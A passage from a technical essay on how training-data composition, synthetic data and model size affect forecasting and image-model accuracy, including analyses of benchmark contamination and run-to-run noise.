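The rendition experiments concern whole styles of image, but a corpus can also lack particular objects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found that a vision-language model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often that concept occurs in the pretraining data, and that linear gains in accuracy take exponentially more examples. For example, if 1,000 pictures of herons gave 40 per cent accuracy and 10,000 gave 50 per cent, reaching 60 per cent would take about 100,000. A model's score on a zero-shot test can therefore mostly reflect how often the tested concepts appeared in its pretraining data.

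Collecting more data of every kind is an inefficient way to improve accuracy on rare concepts, and it works even less well for combinations of concepts. LAION's 400 million image-text pairs contain few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested whether models can handle unseen combinations of concepts they have learned separately.

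They used simple images that vary in two labelled features, such as colour and shape. If each feature has $n$ values, there are $n^2$ combinations. They trained the model on $k$ combinations for each value and tested it on the rest. With three values and one combination each, a model might see red squares, green circles and blue triangles, and then have to name the colour and shape of a red triangle. Quadrupling the number of training images of the same three combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on the unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 per cent lower than on the seen ones.

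Training on more combinations did help. Models trained on fewer than about a tenth of the possible combinations performed at chance on the rest. Accuracy reached 60 to 80 per cent when training included a quarter to three quarters of the combinations, and exceeded 90 per cent on most of the datasets when it included more.

The team also examined how the networks represented the images internally. When training covered many combinations, the list of numbers that the network produced for an image came close to a sum of one part for colour and one for shape. Such a structure makes new combinations easy. Suppose training includes red circles, green circles and green triangles. The representation of a red triangle then follows by arithmetic:

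$$u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{triangle}} = (u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{triangle}}) - (u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{circle}}) + (u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{circle}})$$

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network's representation is an exact sum of independent parts, one for each concept, two combinations per concept value are enough for a classifier to get every unseen combination right. But their networks learned this structure only after training on far more combinations.

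Small classifiers trained on the fixed outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, handled unseen combinations better than a network trained from scratch. But they still improved as their training data covered more combinations. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Because the pretrained models differed in size, architecture and training data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

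These artificial images have two features, while photographs vary in many more. But the finding may help explain why synthetic series are so useful in forecasting, since KernelSynth produces many combinations of trend, cycle and noise that no real corpus contains.

### Synthetic images

Image generators could in principle fill gaps in the same way. A developer can prompt for any concept or combination and use the prompt as the label or caption. The results have been less encouraging than in forecasting.

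Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained ImageNet classifiers on up to 64 million images from three generators, Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse. Error on real ImageNet photographs fell as a power law up to about 4 million images, but more slowly than with real training images, mainly because the generators couldn't generate some classes correctly. Beyond 4 million images the improvement slowed. A larger classifier stayed close to the power law up to 8 million, so the smaller one had probably run out of capacity.

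On sketches and renditions, however, classifiers trained on enough synthetic images from Muse beat classifiers trained on the real ImageNet, which has only 1.3 million training images. Stable Diffusion images worked especially well there when generated with CLIP's standard 80 prompts, even though those prompts gave worse results on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Several of the prompts ask for drawings and other renditions, so the training data probably covered the "new" distribution here too.

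The same team trained CLIP models of one size on real LAION images, synthetic images generated from the same captions, or both. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 15 image datasets.

| Captions | Synthetic only | Real only | Both | Gain over real only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% | 6.6 points |
| 4 million | 21.0% | 31.4% | 36.9% | 5.5 points |
| 16 million | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% | 2.1 points |
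| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 1.1 points |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 0.4 points |

As in forecasting, mixing real and synthetic images beat using either alone, but the advantage nearly vanished once real images were plentiful. The model went through the captions 32 times at every scale, and in the mixed runs each caption had two different images, so the synthetic images mainly added variety when the dataset had little. A larger model might still benefit from them at 371 million captions, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

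Image generators learn from real images, so Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, asked whether it would be better to use those real images directly. They studied Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the public dataset LAION. For each of five classification tasks, they generated one set of relevant images with Stable Diffusion and searched LAION for a second set of real ones, then fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set.

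The retrieved real images matched or beat the synthetic ones on every task, with the largest gap in identifying aircraft models. After fine-tuning on 139,000 images, a simple classifier on top of the network reached 68.7 per cent accuracy with synthetic images and 82.7 with real ones, up from 64.9 beforehand. It took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding synthetic images to the real ones made the result worse. Many of the generated aircraft had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, details that distinguish one model from another.

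Geng and colleagues studied fine-tuning and didn't measure robustness, so their result doesn't establish how synthetic images affect pretraining. But it suggests a reason for the difference from forecasting. KernelSynth doesn't learn from real series, so there is no larger set of real training series to search instead. For images, Geng and colleagues suggest generating combinations that are rare or absent in the generator's training data, where a search for real images would find few examples.

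In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that newer image generators can make worse training data, even though they follow prompts better and produce more realistic pictures. They used each of thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 training images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They then trained standard classifiers on the images and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, accuracy tended to fall with newer generators. Average precision in object detection, which requires the model to locate objects, also declined.

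| Training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 6.1 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 3.1 |

The team's main explanation is a loss of variety. They measured coverage, the share of real images that had a similar generated image. When prompted with class names, many of the newer generators produced attractive pictures that covered only a small part of the range of real ones. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised these pictures easily, but one trained on the pictures did badly on real photographs. Fan and colleagues had found a similar trade-off within a single generator, where settings that made pictures match the prompt more closely also made them less varied.

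Fine texture was a separate weakness. Most of these generators work on a compressed version of the image, and compressing and restoring real photographs alone reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73.0 to about 70 per cent. That loss was nearly the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, so it can't explain why newer generators do worse.

Detailed prompts recovered much of the variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe real training images in two or three sentences and used these descriptions as prompts for the generators. Accuracy rose, most of all for the generators that had done worst with class names, although texture barely improved. But a developer who has real images to describe could train on them directly. The experiments are also small, and nearly all the generators used the same guidance setting, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. Fan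 and colleagues found that the best setting differs between generators, so tuning it for each one might have narrowed the gap between old and new generators.

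## How to compare a change of data with a change of size

Model size is a number, and doubling it is the same proportional change at 30 million parameters as at 3 billion. Data composition is a choice among corpora, which has no comparable scale. The ratio of real to synthetic data is a number, but two corpora with the same ratio can contain very different series, and a shift from 100 to 75 per cent real data has no obvious equivalent in parameters. People who claim that data or size "matters more" can therefore mean different things, which need different evidence.

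| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Changing the data moved the score further than changing the size | A sweep over each, with a reason for the ranges chosen |
| A developer gains more per unit of compute from better data | The cost of each change and its gain from the developer's present starting point |
| Data explains more of the variation among released models | A regression over many models |

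The share of variation among released models that data explains can differ from the improvement a model would get from better data. If every developer used the same corpus, data would explain none of the variation, even if a better corpus would greatly improve every model.

### Range, starting point and metric

Wen and colleagues ran experiments that allow a direct comparison. They trained their plain Transformer on the full corpus at 33 million parameters and at full size, and they also trained the full-size model on real series alone. Dai and colleagues count 257.9 million parameters in the full-size model, and IBM gives a rounded figure of 260 million.

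| Change | CRPS | Reduction | MASE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real series only, to the full corpus (258 million parameters) | 0.542 to 0.483 | 10.9% | 0.790 to 0.712 | 9.9% |
| 33 to 258 million parameters (full corpus) | 0.509 to 0.483 | 5.1% | 0.731 to 0.712 | 2.6% |

Changing the data affected CRPS about twice as much as changing the model size did, and MASE almost four times as much. This difference suggests that the larger model mainly improved the uncertainty estimates, because MASE scores only the median forecast.

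The result also depends on the range of sizes, which here is 7.8-fold. If CRPS fell at a constant rate across that range, each doubling of model size lowered it by about 1.8 per cent. Over a 625-fold range, like that of the Toto 2.0 family, the same rate would lower CRPS by about 15 per cent, more than the change of data did.

The starting corpus matters just as much. Moving from KernelSynth alone to the full corpus would lower CRPS by 17 per cent, but a developer who already had the full corpus would gain much less from changing the data. Wen and colleagues also trained a version on 10 million mixed series instead of 4 million, drawn from more datasets. On the TIME benchmark, which neither version was trained on, its CRPS was only 1.2 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 2.3). Doubling the parameters would probably have lowered CRPS slightly more, although that estimate comes from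 a different benchmark, GIFT-Eval.

### Steps, tokens or compute

Wen and colleagues trained both model sizes for the same number of steps and on the same number of tokens, which are patches in forecasting. The larger model therefore used about 7.8 times as much computation. Matching the two runs in another way would test something different.

| Held equal | 33 million parameters | 258 million parameters | What the comparison measures |
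|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and tokens | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Gain from size together with the extra compute |
| Training compute | About 780,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Gain from spending a fixed budget on size instead of longer training |
| Convergence | Until scores stop improving | Until scores stop improving | What each size can reach with enough training |

Wen and colleagues ran only the comparison in the top row. Their models were still improving at 100,000 steps, so at equal compute the small model would probably close some of the 5 per cent gap and might even overtake the larger one. The change of data needs no extra training compute, so its 11 per cent gain would remain at equal compute, leaving aside the compute used to generate the synthetic series.

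Training to convergence could favour size instead. Khwaja and colleagues report that their models with 4 million and 22 million parameters had converged by 400,000 steps, while the three larger ones were still improving, so they trained those for 600,500 steps. Stopping all five at 400,000 steps would have understated what the largest models could do.

Models trained on the same number of tokens can still have seen different amounts of data. A window of 4,096 values is 256 tokens for Wen and colleagues' model but 128 for Toto 2.0, because Toto's patches are twice as long. Wen and colleagues call their matched token budget "nominal". They pad short series to 8,192 values, so a corpus of short series gives the model fewer real observations per step than a corpus of long ones.

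### Parameter-equivalent gains

Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain puts different improvements in one unit, and the same idea works for parameters. The parameter-equivalent gain of a better corpus is $N'/N$, where $N$ is the size of the model trained on it and $N'$ the size that a model trained on the old corpus would need to perform equally well. If error follows a power law in size with exponent $\alpha$, then

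$$\frac{N'}{N} = \left(\frac{E_{\text{old}}}{E_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the errors with the old and new corpora at size $N$. The exponent for CRPS comes from the two sizes that Wen and colleagues trained:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.509/0.483)}{\ln(258/33)} \approx 0.0255$$

The change of data then has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by $(0.542/0.483)^{39}$, or about 90. A model trained only on real series would need roughly 24 billion parameters to match the full-size one. On MASE the exponent is only 0.0128, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 3,300.

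Such figures are sensitive to small changes in error because $\alpha$ is small and the formula raises the error ratio to the power $1/\alpha$. If the 33-million-parameter model had scored 0.504 instead of 0.509, a difference of 1 per cent, the factor on CRPS would be about 260 instead of 90. The calculation also applies the exponent from models trained on the full corpus to a model trained on real series alone, whose exponent nobody has measured.

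Davidson and colleagues often give a lower bound instead of extrapolating. If a small model with an improvement beats a larger model without it, the improvement is equivalent to increasing model size by at least the ratio of their sizes. DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb beat its 8-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama alone, so that change of corpus was equivalent to at least a 2.7-fold increase in parameters. The bound is modest, but it doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

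The equivalence also depends on the test. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, developers fine-tuned a large language model on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. The gain was equivalent to using about 5 times the training compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. This example involves fine-tuning, but a pretraining corpus can also help far more on one test than on another.

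### The comparison across studies

The Unified Scaling Law offers a second estimate of the effect of size, from many released models. Differentiating it with respect to the logarithm of the parameter count gives

$$\frac{\partial \log R}{\partial \log N} = -\beta\log L$$

With $\beta = 0.001846$ and an input length $L$ of 8,192 steps, the exponent is $0.001846 \times 9.01 \approx 0.0166$. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers MASE by about 1.1 per cent. To match the change of data, which lowered MASE from 0.790 to 0.712, a model would need about

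$$\left(\frac{0.790}{0.712}\right)^{1/0.0166} \approx 520$$

times as many parameters. For a 258-million-parameter model, that is about 134 billion, over 50 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

The slope is at least plausible. For the step from 33 to 258 million parameters, the law gives a 3.4 per cent reduction in MASE at this input length, and Wen and colleagues measured a 2.6 per cent reduction. But the factor of 520 is very uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for $\beta$ ran from 0.00090 to 0.00322 when Dai and colleagues resampled the datasets 1,000 times.

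| Value of $\beta$ | Input length | Exponent | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00090 (low end) | 8,192 | 0.0081 | 370,000 times |
| 0.001846 (best estimate) | 2,048 | 0.0141 | 1,600 times |
| 0.001846 (best estimate) | 8,192 | 0.0166 | 520 times |
| 0.00322 (high end) | 8,192 | 0.0290 | 36 times |

Dai and colleagues also fitted a version of the law without model size. Its average prediction error was 9.96 per cent on their own measurements, compared with 10.13 per cent for the full law. The full law was only slightly better on public results and on the Toto models. The differences are within the uncertainty. Size does affect the error in this panel, but so weakly that the law predicts individual points about as well without it.

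The calculation combines results from different tests. Wen and colleagues' 10 per cent is a geometric mean over all 97 GIFT-Eval cases, including short monthly and yearly series. The law describes arithmetic means over 23 tasks, all with more than 1,000 past observations. Under the law, the effect of size grows with the length of the history, so a history of 8,192 steps is nearly the most favourable setting for size, and the factor would be larger on short series.

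Differences in training data also distort the slope. Dai and colleagues estimated it within four model families, which removes most of the differences between developers' corpora. But the larger Toto models trained on more data, and the Moirai family in the fit combines a small model from one release with larger models from the next. If half of the estimated slope came from data instead of size, the true exponent would be half as large, and the increase in size needed to match the change of data would rise from a factor of about 520 to its square, about 270,000. The comparison is too rough to give a specific exchange rate, but it supports the conclusion that, within the sizes tried so far, the change of data was worth far more than one or two doublings of model size.

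### Additive and interacting effects

Every calculation so far assumes that a change of data has the same effect at any model size. A two-by-two table of data and model size illustrates this assumption, and Wen and colleagues' CRPS results fill three of its four cells.

| | Real series only | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million parameters | Not measured | 0.509 |
| 258 million parameters | 0.542 | 0.483 |

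If the effects are additive on a logarithmic scale, each change lowers the error by the same percentage whatever the value of the other factor. The missing value would then be $0.542 \times 0.509 / 0.483 \approx 0.571$. Any other value would indicate an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. The next table contains worked examples for three hypothetical values of the missing cell.

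| Small model, real series only | Gain from data, small model | Gain from size, real series only | Parameters that real data alone would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.550 | 7.5% | 1.5% | About 10 million times |
| 0.571 | 10.9% | 5.1% | About 90 times |
| 0.620 | 17.9% | 12.6% | About 6 times |

With 0.550, a larger model trained on real data alone would hardly do better than a small one, and better data would make the extra size useful. With 0.620, better data would mostly help the small model, and a moderately larger model could make up for a poor corpus. The three values are all compatible with Wen and colleagues' measurements. One more training run would show which is closest.

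DatologyAI's language experiments include results for all four combinations of data mix and model size. The BeyondWeb mix added almost the same number of points at both sizes, so the effects of data and size were nearly additive.

Whether the effects of data and size are additive also depends on the scale used to measure error. Suppose better data lowers a small model's error from 0.80 to 0.72 and a large model's from 0.40 to 0.32. Both errors fall by 0.08, so the effects are additive in raw error. But the small model's error falls by 10% and the large model's by 20%, so the effects interact on a percentage scale. If the ranking of two corpora changes with model size, the effects interact on both scales.

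### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment trains a model at every combination of the factors, several times each. For forecasting, a reasonable design would use the four widths in Wen and colleagues' sweep, from about 35 million to 252 million parameters, and five real-synthetic ratios, with three runs of each combination. The analysis would then split the logarithm of each run's error into parts:

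$$\log E_{ijk} = \mu + s_i + d_j + g_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ the effect of size $i$, $d_j$ the effect of data mix $j$, $g_{ij}$ the interaction between them and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ the noise in run $k$. If the $g_{ij}$ are no larger than noise alone would produce, the effects of size and data are additive, and a developer can study them separately. If the interactions are larger, their pattern shows how the effect of a mix changes with size.

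Repeated runs are needed to separate the interaction from noise. Of the 60 degrees of freedom in 60 runs, the average and the two main effects use 8 and the interaction uses 12, which leaves 40 for estimating noise. With one run per combination, there would be none left to estimate noise.

An additive model can fit well, as Patel and Han's did, even if the ranking of corpora changes with model size. When a grid includes both very poor and very good corpora, the gaps between them account for most of the variance, so the two best corpora could change places from one model size to the next with little effect on the fit.

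Several choices would keep the comparison clean:

- Synthetic series should replace real ones, so that the number of distinct series stays constant while the mix changes.
- The ratio should refer to the series drawn in training, not to those in storage.
- Each size needs its own learning rate and weight decay, or a tested method for transferring them.
- The team should save scores throughout training, and train some of the small models for much longer, so that others can compare the sizes at equal steps and at equal compute.

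The basic version would be feasible. Wen and colleagues reproduced their full-size run in about 52 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, after speeding up the code. If computing time grows in proportion to parameters, the 60 runs would take about 1,500 processor-hours, or eight days on eight chips. Tuning and the longer runs for small models would add to that.

### What regressions over released models can identify

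A cheaper approach is to study models that already exist. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected 92 openly released language models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, all pretrained from scratch with no further training. The team recorded each model's size, number of training tokens and architecture details, along with the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text in its corpus. Because many developers don't publish these shares, the team also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted them by type, as a rough guide to its training data.

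For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained a tree-based regression to predict a model's score and tested it on models not used in training. One version used only size and token count. The other could also use the remaining features, which they added one at a time as long as the prediction error kept falling. The table gives the average prediction error for five of the benchmarks. Errors are in percentage points, except for MathQA, which uses a different score multiplied by 100.

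| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens | With other features | Reduction from other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MathQA (mathematics problems) | 7.57 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

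The added features improved prediction on every benchmark, by 3 to 28 per cent, so size and token count alone are not enough to predict how well a language model does. They still account for most of what the regression could predict. On HellaSwag, these two lowered the error by 8.33 points compared with guessing the median, and the other features lowered it by a further 0.75.

That split depends on the order in which the features entered the regression. If developers with larger models also tended to have better corpora, entering size first would attribute some of the effect of data to size. Entering the data features first would attribute more to data, without changing the final prediction much. So the 3 to 28 per cent measures what the other features add once size and token count are known. It isn't data's share of performance, and some of it comes from architecture and the generated texts.

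The estimated improvement is probably also somewhat too high, because the team chose features by how much each one lowered the prediction error on the same 92 models. The significance tests compare 50 random splits of those models, so they don't show how well the result would hold for a new set of models.

Corpus quality can confound estimates of the effect of size from released models. Suppose that $\log E = -a\log N - bQ$, where $E$ is error, $N$ is model size and $Q$ is corpus quality, and that $Q$ rises by $d$ on average for each unit of $\log N$. A regression that leaves out $Q$ then gives a slope of $-(a + bd)$ for size, and adding more models with the same pattern will not separate $a$ from $bd$. Including a measure of $Q$ helps only if some models combine a large size with a poor corpus or a small size with a good one. These combinations are scarce because developers rarely train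 a large model on a corpus they know to be poor.

Released models are also a selected group. Liu and colleagues point out that variants that performed badly may never be released, and nobody can correct for models they can't observe. They tested for a related bias, in which noise makes effects look larger than they are, and found that architectural choices such as position encoding had only small effects after correction. Their sample has few models above 50 billion parameters, and tree-based regressions can't extrapolate beyond the sizes in the data.

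Such a regression is good for suggesting experiments. In Liu and colleagues' data, models with more code in their corpora did better at programming and worse on several language tests, with 15 to 25 per cent code as a reasonable compromise. Models whose generated texts resembled web pages did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions. The team then pretrained models with 460 million parameters on different shares of code and web text. The results for code broadly matched the regression. The evidence for web text was mixed. Accuracy on TruthfulQA followed the predicted trend, but the loss was slightly lower with 50 per cent web text than with 30. These results came from early checkpoints, after 10 billion tokens of a schedule designed for 100 billion. Because all the models were the same size, the experiments test whether the data effects are real at that size,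 but not whether the best share of code changes as models grow.

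## Test overlap, run-to-run noise and missing baselines

All three views rest on benchmark scores, and a good score shows zero-shot ability only if the model has not trained on the test data. This is hard to guarantee in forecasting because pretraining corpora and benchmarks draw on the same public archives. A developer who enlarges a corpus may accidentally add test data, and the resulting gain in scores would look like a benefit of better composition.

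### A corpus that overlaps 23 test cases

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of their full-size model that differ in test overlap. Both used the same real and KernelSynth series and the same number of training steps. The clean version also had 4 million mixtures of real series, with everything that overlapped GIFT-Eval removed. The other version had 10 million mixtures, some made from datasets that appear in 23 of GIFT-Eval's 97 test cases.

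| Test | Metric | Clean corpus | Overlapping corpus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, all 97 cases | MASE | 0.712 | 0.696 | −2.2% |
| | CRPS | 0.483 | 0.480 | −0.6% |
| TIME, 98 cases | MASE | 0.669 | 0.660 | −1.4% |
| | CRPS | 0.556 | 0.549 | −1.2% |

The overlapping model leads on the full GIFT-Eval benchmark, either because it forecasts better in general or because it trained on data from some of the test datasets. On the 74 cases that neither corpus overlaps, its lead narrows, and the clean model is slightly ahead on CRPS. A general improvement would have appeared on these cases too, so the CRPS lead must come from the other 23. Because the benchmark takes a geometric mean over cases, the model must lead by about 2.6 per cent on those 23 to lead by 0.6 per cent on all 97. It could have gained this lead without memorising any test values, since a model trained on blends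 of a dataset can also learn what such data typically looks like.

Neither corpus contains any of TIME's datasets, so exposure to test data can't explain the 1.2 to 1.4 per cent lead on TIME. The extra mixtures seem to have improved forecasting slightly, though oddly not on the unseen GIFT-Eval cases.

The two corpora differ in their number of mixtures, their source datasets and their overlap with the test data. The TIME comparison removes only the effect of overlap. Training a third model on 10 million mixtures of the clean datasets would isolate the effect of the number of mixtures, which may well be the smallest of the three. If the sampler treats the mixtures as one dataset among roughly 130, each model drew only about 1.5 million mixtures during training, fewer than either corpus contains.

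This overlap doesn't explain the main result on composition, the 11 per cent gain from adding synthetic and mixed series to real ones, because that result came from the clean model.

### Which leading models trained on overlapping data

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) identified 401 datasets used with 22 published forecasting models. Only 6 per cent had never been used to train any of them. Australian electricity demand, for example, was part of Lag-Llama's pretraining data but served as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM.

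Such overlaps are easy to miss because datasets change name and form as people copy them between repositories. One copy of the Australian data has a different name and values a thousand times smaller. The Chronos corpus contains solar power records from every US state at intervals of five minutes and one hour, while GIFT-Eval tests on the Alabama records at intervals from ten minutes to a week. Image benchmarks have the same problem. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that pretraining datasets contained images from every benchmark it examined.

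The table combines the corpora that Wen and colleagues list for competing models with other sources' reports of overlap. LOTSA is a large public collection of time series that includes some GIFT-Eval datasets.

| Model | Real data in pretraining | Overlap with GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | GIFT-Eval's pretraining corpus and training split, internal operations data | Yes, earlier stretches of the test datasets |
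| Chronos-2 | Chronos corpus | Possible, through the solar records |
| Sundial | Parts of the Chronos corpus and LOTSA, finance, sensor data | Unclear, because the developers say they removed overlaps but don't list them |
| TiRex-1.1 | Parts of GIFT-Eval's pretraining corpus and the Chronos corpus | The developers revised the model to fix leakage in the first release |
| TimesFM-2.5 | GIFT-Eval's pretraining corpus, Wikipedia page views, Google Trends | None apparent |
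| FlowState | GIFT-Eval's pretraining corpus | None apparent |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog's own monitoring records | None apparent |

The GIFT-Eval leaderboard tracks leakage of test data in a column of its own, separately from the zero-shot tag.

Toto 2.0 offers the strongest test of generalisation in the table because its training corpus contains no public series, so it can't include a renamed or rescaled copy of a test dataset. Its three largest models took the first three places on TIME. The 2.5-billion-parameter model has a CRPS of 0.532 there, about 3 per cent below the 0.549 that Wen and colleagues report for Chronos-2.

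Datadog's settings are less independent of the benchmark. Khwaja and colleagues tuned them, including the shares of real and synthetic data, on GIFT-Eval's validation data, so the chosen shares suit GIFT-Eval. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a similar problem in language models, where developers who use their knowledge of the evaluation during training distort comparisons between models even if no test data leaks.

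The results are a little less regular on TIME, which Datadog did not use for tuning. Larger models still generally forecast better, but the 313-million-parameter model beats the 1-billion one on both rank measures and has the best MASE in the family.

### How much overlap helps

Early evidence suggested that test overlap could have a large effect. Aksu and colleagues retrained the first Moirai model on their clean corpus and compared it with the original, which had trained on some of the test datasets. The original did better on most of the affected datasets, particularly at long forecast lengths. But the two versions were trained on entirely different corpora, so some of the difference may not come from overlap. In a narrower comparison, *Super-Linear* (2025) retrained a small forecasting model without the three datasets that its training data shared with GIFT-Eval. Its scores changed only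 marginally, with some improving and others getting worse.

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) used daily rainfall from US weather stations to try to put an upper limit on the benefit. They confirmed value by value that some of the stations are in the Chronos corpus, while others nearby are not. The two groups cover the same years and similar weather, so if training on a station's own record helps, the stations in the corpus should be easier to forecast.

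Four Chronos models, with 20 million to 709 million parameters, did slightly worse on stations in their training corpus than on other stations. The stations in the corpus were harder to forecast, and models from three other families, whose published corpora don't include them, did worse on them too. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues concluded that training on a station's record lowered the Chronos models' loss by at most about 5 per cent, or 5.7 per cent if neighbouring stations are counted as one. The study could reliably detect only differences of 11.5 per cent or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

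The team then planted copies of rainfall records in a small training corpus and continued training six models on it. An exposure is one pass over a complete planted record.

| Model | Exposures before exact copies had a detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 8 to 10 |
| TimesFM, 200 million and 500 million | 9 to 10 |
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 |
| Moirai, small | None up to 320 |

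In actual pretraining, Chronos processes each day of such a record about once and has about a 1 in 550 chance of processing a particular 576-day stretch as a single example. That explains why the team found so little effect in the released models. Blends of the planted records with other series had a consistent effect only in TimesFM, so Wen and colleagues' model is unlikely to have memorised test values from its mixtures.

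The larger Chronos model needed about half as many exposures as the smaller one, so a contaminated corpus could exaggerate the benefit of size by inflating larger models' scores more. Among the released Chronos models, however, the estimated effect of overlap did not grow with model size over a 35-fold range.

Language models seem to be more sensitive to test overlap. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to pretraining corpora. A single copy pushed almost every model's loss on the test below the estimated minimum for a clean corpus. The models' ability to solve the problems hardly changed with ten copies or fewer, but reached its ceiling at about a hundred.

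A model can also benefit from training data that is related to the test data but not part of it. Meyer and colleagues call this indirect leakage. They trained a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index during the crash of early 2020. In one version, the data for the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. Up to the start of May, the version with the 2020 data had an average error of about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten repeated runs. After that the two were almost equal. No check for duplicate series would catch this kind of leakage, so Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data recorded after the newest model in the comparison finished training.

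### The paired bootstrap

Chance also enters through the choice of test datasets. Wen and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Group the 97 GIFT-Eval cases into 55 clusters, one for each combination of dataset and sampling frequency. The three forecast lengths of one dataset stay together, because they use the same series.
2. Draw 55 clusters at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Clusters with one forecast length and clusters with three are drawn separately, to keep their numbers constant.
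3. Compute both models' scores on this new set of cases, and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the ratios.

Testing both models on the same cases is essential. Normalised CRPS varies between cases with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so each model's average would be uncertain by about 0.02 if the cases were independent. The leading models differ by much less than that. Using the same cases removes most of this variation from the comparison, because a hard case raises both models' errors.

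The intervals show how the ratio might change with a different selection of similar datasets, but not how it might change if the developers trained the models again. Training starts from random weights and processes examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Wen and colleagues trained each full-size version once, as most developers do.

The 20 reported intervals also aren't adjusted for multiple comparisons, so about one of them would exclude 1 by chance even if all the models were equally good.

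### How large a difference means anything

Repeating a training run can change the score. In a side experiment on patch sizes, Wen and colleagues retrained their standard configuration on 32 newer processors instead of 96 older ones. CRPS was 0.487 instead of 0.483, and MASE was 0.719 instead of 0.712, differences of 0.8 and 1.0 per cent. The table compares the CRPS difference of 0.004 with other differences in the same study.

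| Comparison | Difference in CRPS | Multiple of the repeat difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real series only, or the full corpus | 0.059 | 15 |
| Scattered hiding of patches, or blocks of eight | 0.034 | 8.5 |
| 33 million parameters, or 258 million | 0.026 | 6.5 |
| Patches of 32 values, or 16 | 0.010 | 2.5 |
| Window of 2,048 values, or 4,096 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| Clean corpus, or overlapping corpus | 0.003 | 0.75 |
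| Blocks of four hidden patches, or eight | 0.002 | 0.5 |

If two runs of one recipe typically differ by 0.004, a difference between two single runs should be at least about 0.008 before it is treated as real. This threshold is rough because it comes from one repeat, and the hardware also changed. The large effects of data composition and model size on CRPS are well above it. Increasing model size from 33 million to 258 million parameters lowered MASE by 0.019, less than three times the repeat difference of 0.007. This is weaker evidence that size matters, although the steady improvement across the size sweeps supports the same conclusion. If size had no effect, four runs would fall in exact order of size only one time in 24.

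The overlapping model's lead on TIME is more doubtful. Its interval excludes 1, but the lead of 1.2 to 1.4 per cent is not much larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. The ranking of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on GIFT-Eval is also doubtful, because their scores differ by only 0.005.

Averages also hide large differences on individual datasets. The overlapping model's MASE is 15 per cent lower than the clean model's on long forecasts of Australian solar power, but 6 per cent higher on short forecasts for one coastal dataset. Among 14 models on GIFT-Eval, the clean model ranks first in some cases and last in at least one.

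### Classical methods on new data

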